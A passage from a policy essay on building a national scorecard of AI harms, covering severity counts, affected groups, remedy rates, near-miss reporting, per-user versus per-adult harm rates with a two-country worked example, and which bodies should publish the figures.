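| Warnings of rare disasters | Critical systems that failed or skipped a safety test | All critical systems in use | Inspections, safety drills | Safety regulator |

Surveys can measure common harms such as scams, but the scorecard would have to take deaths and serious injuries from official records because they are too rare for surveys to measure well. If 12 people in every 100,000 suffer a serious AI harm in a year, a survey of 10,000 adults will find about one victim. Estimating that rate to within 25% would require interviewing about half a million people.

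MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* already rates the severity of ten types of harm, such as physical harm and financial loss, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). MIT's *How is AI harming us?* reports that a language model has applied such ratings to 1,600 incidents. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* explains that a separate scale was necessary because MIT's older list sorted incidents by type of risk and had no category for some harms that policymakers want to track.

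Publishers should report the number of harms at each severity level rather than an average. Suppose a country records 100 minor harms (level 2) and 10 grave ones (level 4) in one year, then 300 and 20 the next. Grave harms have doubled, but average severity has fallen from 2.18 to 2.13 because minor harms have tripled.

Incident records provide some evidence of who is harmed. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that 39 percent of the incidents in the AI Incident Database harmed the public, 35 percent harmed users and 34 percent harmed vulnerable people. Some incidents harmed more than one group. "The public" here means people going about ordinary civic life, such as walking down a street or crossing a border, who had no way to opt out. In *AI Harmonics* (2025), vulnerable groups had the most incidents of physical harm, with 22 compared to 14 for users. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in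 Practice* (2026) examines 1,331 incidents related to children and concludes that the harm does not come mainly from narrow technical errors, so an accuracy test would miss much of it.

These shares depend on which cases reach the news, and they don't account for the size of each group. The ratio of one group's risk to everyone else's is more useful than the group's share of the population or of the harm. If a minority makes up 10 percent of the population and suffers 25 percent of the harm, its members face three times the risk that everyone else does.

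Completeness is the hardest figure to produce because it requires matching individual cases across sources. Even without matching, several incomplete sources can together show where harm is concentrated. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026) combines five, including complaints to the FBI, Internet Watch Foundation reports on child abuse images and surveys of victims. It finds that deepfake harm consists mostly of intimate images, voice-clone scams and manipulated material passed among peers, rather than fake videos of politicians. It presents this as a general pattern, not an estimate of total harm.

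A remedy rate depends on people being able to ask for a remedy. *Between Niti and Nyaya* applies its checks on complaint and correction to North Carolina, using interviews with nine members of the state's AI council and policy documents from 19 states. North Carolina tells its agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but the same document says that it creates no enforceable right. The White House's 2025 rules kept the right to appeal but dropped an earlier requirement to tell people that AI was involved. People who don't know AI was involved can hardly appeal its use, so the statistics will not show any delay in giving them a remedy.

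The 90-day measure also counts unresolved harms, which an average time to remedy among closed cases leaves out. If an agency confirms 100 harms, corrects 60 within a month and leaves 40 unresolved for years, its average for closed cases is under a month, but it has corrected only 60 percent within 90 days. The ombudsman should also publish how many complaints the agency rejected, since an agency could improve its remedy rate by refusing to confirm difficult cases.

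Near-miss reports are valuable for rare disasters, but a scorecard shouldn't mark a country down for having many of them, because that would discourage reporting. Abraham and colleagues suggest legal protection for companies that disclose near misses, and reporting deadlines that range from 24 hours for the worst incidents to 15 days for the mildest. The result of a test that every operator must take is a safer indicator than the number of near misses. For example, a regulator could check each year whether a power company can switch off its AI controls and run the grid by hand.

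### Adoption, harm and benefit side by side

Governments will keep publishing adoption figures, and they have good reasons to. A scorecard could print each figure next to a measure of harm and a measure of benefit from the same sector.

| Sector | Adoption | Harm | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer screening | Share of clinics using AI | False alarms per 1,000 women | Fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings |
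| Schools | Share of pupils using an AI tutor each week | Share of classes that do worse than similar classes in exams without AI | Average gain in those exams |
| Robotaxis | Driverless miles | Serious crashes per million miles | Serious crashes avoided, compared with human drivers |
| Welfare benefits | Share of claims that AI checks | Eligible people wrongly refused per 10,000 claims | Days saved in reaching a correct decision |
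| Social work | Share of staff using AI transcripts | Serious errors per 100 transcripts | Extra hours spent with families |

The harm and benefit figures, like the harm rate for the hospital triage tool, need to be compared with outcomes without AI. Markson reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, in its briefing on productivity claims, also recommends tracking user satisfaction and how costs and benefits are distributed among different people.

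Companies hold much of the missing data, especially on how often people use each product. Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft for testing, covers what companies should tell investors and others about AI, including metrics and targets. The recommendations are voluntary, so a regulator that needs the number of uses would have to require companies to report it.

### Two countries of ten million adults

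Suppose two countries each have 10 million adults, and AI seriously harms people in both.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 10 million | 10 million |
| AI users | 6 million | 3 million |
| Serious harms in a year | 1,200 | 900 |
| Harms per 100,000 users | 20 | 30 |
| Harms per 100,000 adults | 12 | 9 |

Country A has a lower rate of harm per user, and country B has a lower rate per adult. Both rates are correct. The rate per user measures how much harm comes with a given amount of use, which matters to a regulator deciding whether products are safe enough. The rate per adult measures harm across the whole country, which matters to a health minister planning treatment or a treasury setting aside money for compensation.

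The rate per adult equals the share of adults who use AI times the rate per user, which is 0.6 × 20 = 12 in A and 0.3 × 30 = 9 in B. B has the lower total only because fewer of its people use AI. If use in B rose from 30 to 40 percent of adults and its products got no safer, it would have 1,200 harms, the same as A. A government in B that wants more adoption should therefore worry about the rate per user first.

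Choosing between the rates to decide which country governs AI better is a value judgement. If the number of users and the number of harms both double, the rate per user stays the same, so a government that judges itself by that rate treats the extra harm as an acceptable result of wider use. The rate per adult doubles, even if the new users gained far more than the victims lost. Better data on benefits would show whether the benefits of wider use outweighed the harms, but no data can show whether one person's gain justifies another's injury.

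That question matters most when the victims don't use AI. Suppose 480 of A's victims and 90 of B's are non-users, such as pedestrians or people whose faces appear in fake images. A has 4 million non-users and B has 7 million, so the harm rate among non-users is 12 per 100,000 in A and about 1.3 in B. An adult who doesn't use AI is roughly nine times as likely to be harmed by it in A as in B, even though A has the lower rate per user.

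Incomplete records could overturn the comparison. If A records 80 percent of its serious harms and B only 40 percent, the true totals are 1,500 for A and 2,250 for B. B then does worse on both measures, with 75 harms per 100,000 users compared with 25 for A, and 22.5 per 100,000 adults compared with 15 for A.

### Who should publish it

A ministry responsible for promoting AI shouldn't publish the harm figures, because a bad result would count against its own policy. Statistics offices are a better choice for the national totals. Many already publish unemployment and crime figures that embarrass the government, on dates that ministers don't choose. Sector regulators would still have to supply the cases. Voluntary reports should go to a body without the power to punish, just as NASA collects them from pilots.

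The Dutch data protection authority offers a partial precedent. It reports on AI risks twice a year, with concrete cases and an "AI-Impactbarometer", according to Waag's *Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens — Rapportage AI en Algoritmes Nederland (RAN)*. In March 2026 it used its report to criticise the government for slow progress on supervision and on the "visibility of incidents", according to MLex's *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government* (2026). A department that reports to the minister in charge would have found it harder to publish such criticism.

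Measurement institutes have the technical skills but are not always independent of government. Britain's new Centre for AI Measurement, at the National Physical Laboratory, is part of an £11 million fund designed to accelerate the safe development of AI, according to ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future*. It could design good tests, and another body could publish the national results. Researchers outside government are more independent but can't compel anyone to report. MIT's *Incident timeline* warns that its data come from a language model's reading of reports that the public and experts chose to submit.

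The costs of collecting this data vary widely. It is cheap to add questions to an existing survey or to require companies to report figures they already hold. Investigating whether AI contributed to a patient's death takes specialists and time, so a country might investigate a random sample of deaths instead of all of them.

Poorer countries would struggle to produce all seven indicators. They could begin with one or two sectors where AI already affects many people, such as mobile lending, and share investigators with their neighbours. Abraham and colleagues propose regional AI safety hubs that would train local investigators and offer anonymous reporting channels. The Global Index on Responsible AI shows that a publisher can hire a local researcher in each of 135 countries, although reading policy documents is much easier than investigating injuries. If a country has no figure for an indicator,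 the scorecard should leave it blank. A zero would reward the country for not looking, and an estimate based on its income or other scores would have little to do with harm.

### Whether to rank countries

A single rank attracts attention, and governments respond to it, as they did to Doing Business. But a rank would require weighting deaths against lost income, and harms per user against harms per adult, and most readers would never see those choices. Adeleke and colleagues publish a ranking but advise people to read it alongside the underlying evidence. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares the written policies of seven countries and the EU and keeps the categories visible, with public benefit assessed separately from protection. A harm scorecard has even more reason to keep its categories visible, since its figures would be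 less certain than a reading of legal texts.

Publishers could instead show each indicator separately, with its margin of error, and call one country better than another only where the difference is larger than that margin. Newspapers would probably build their own rankings from the results, but they would have to choose the weights themselves and could be asked to defend them.

Comparing a country with its own past is often safer than comparing it with others. If a country always records 30 percent of its harms, its count will be far too low but its trend will be roughly right, because the same error affects every year. The trend is no longer reliable when reporting improves, so the completeness figure should appear next to it.
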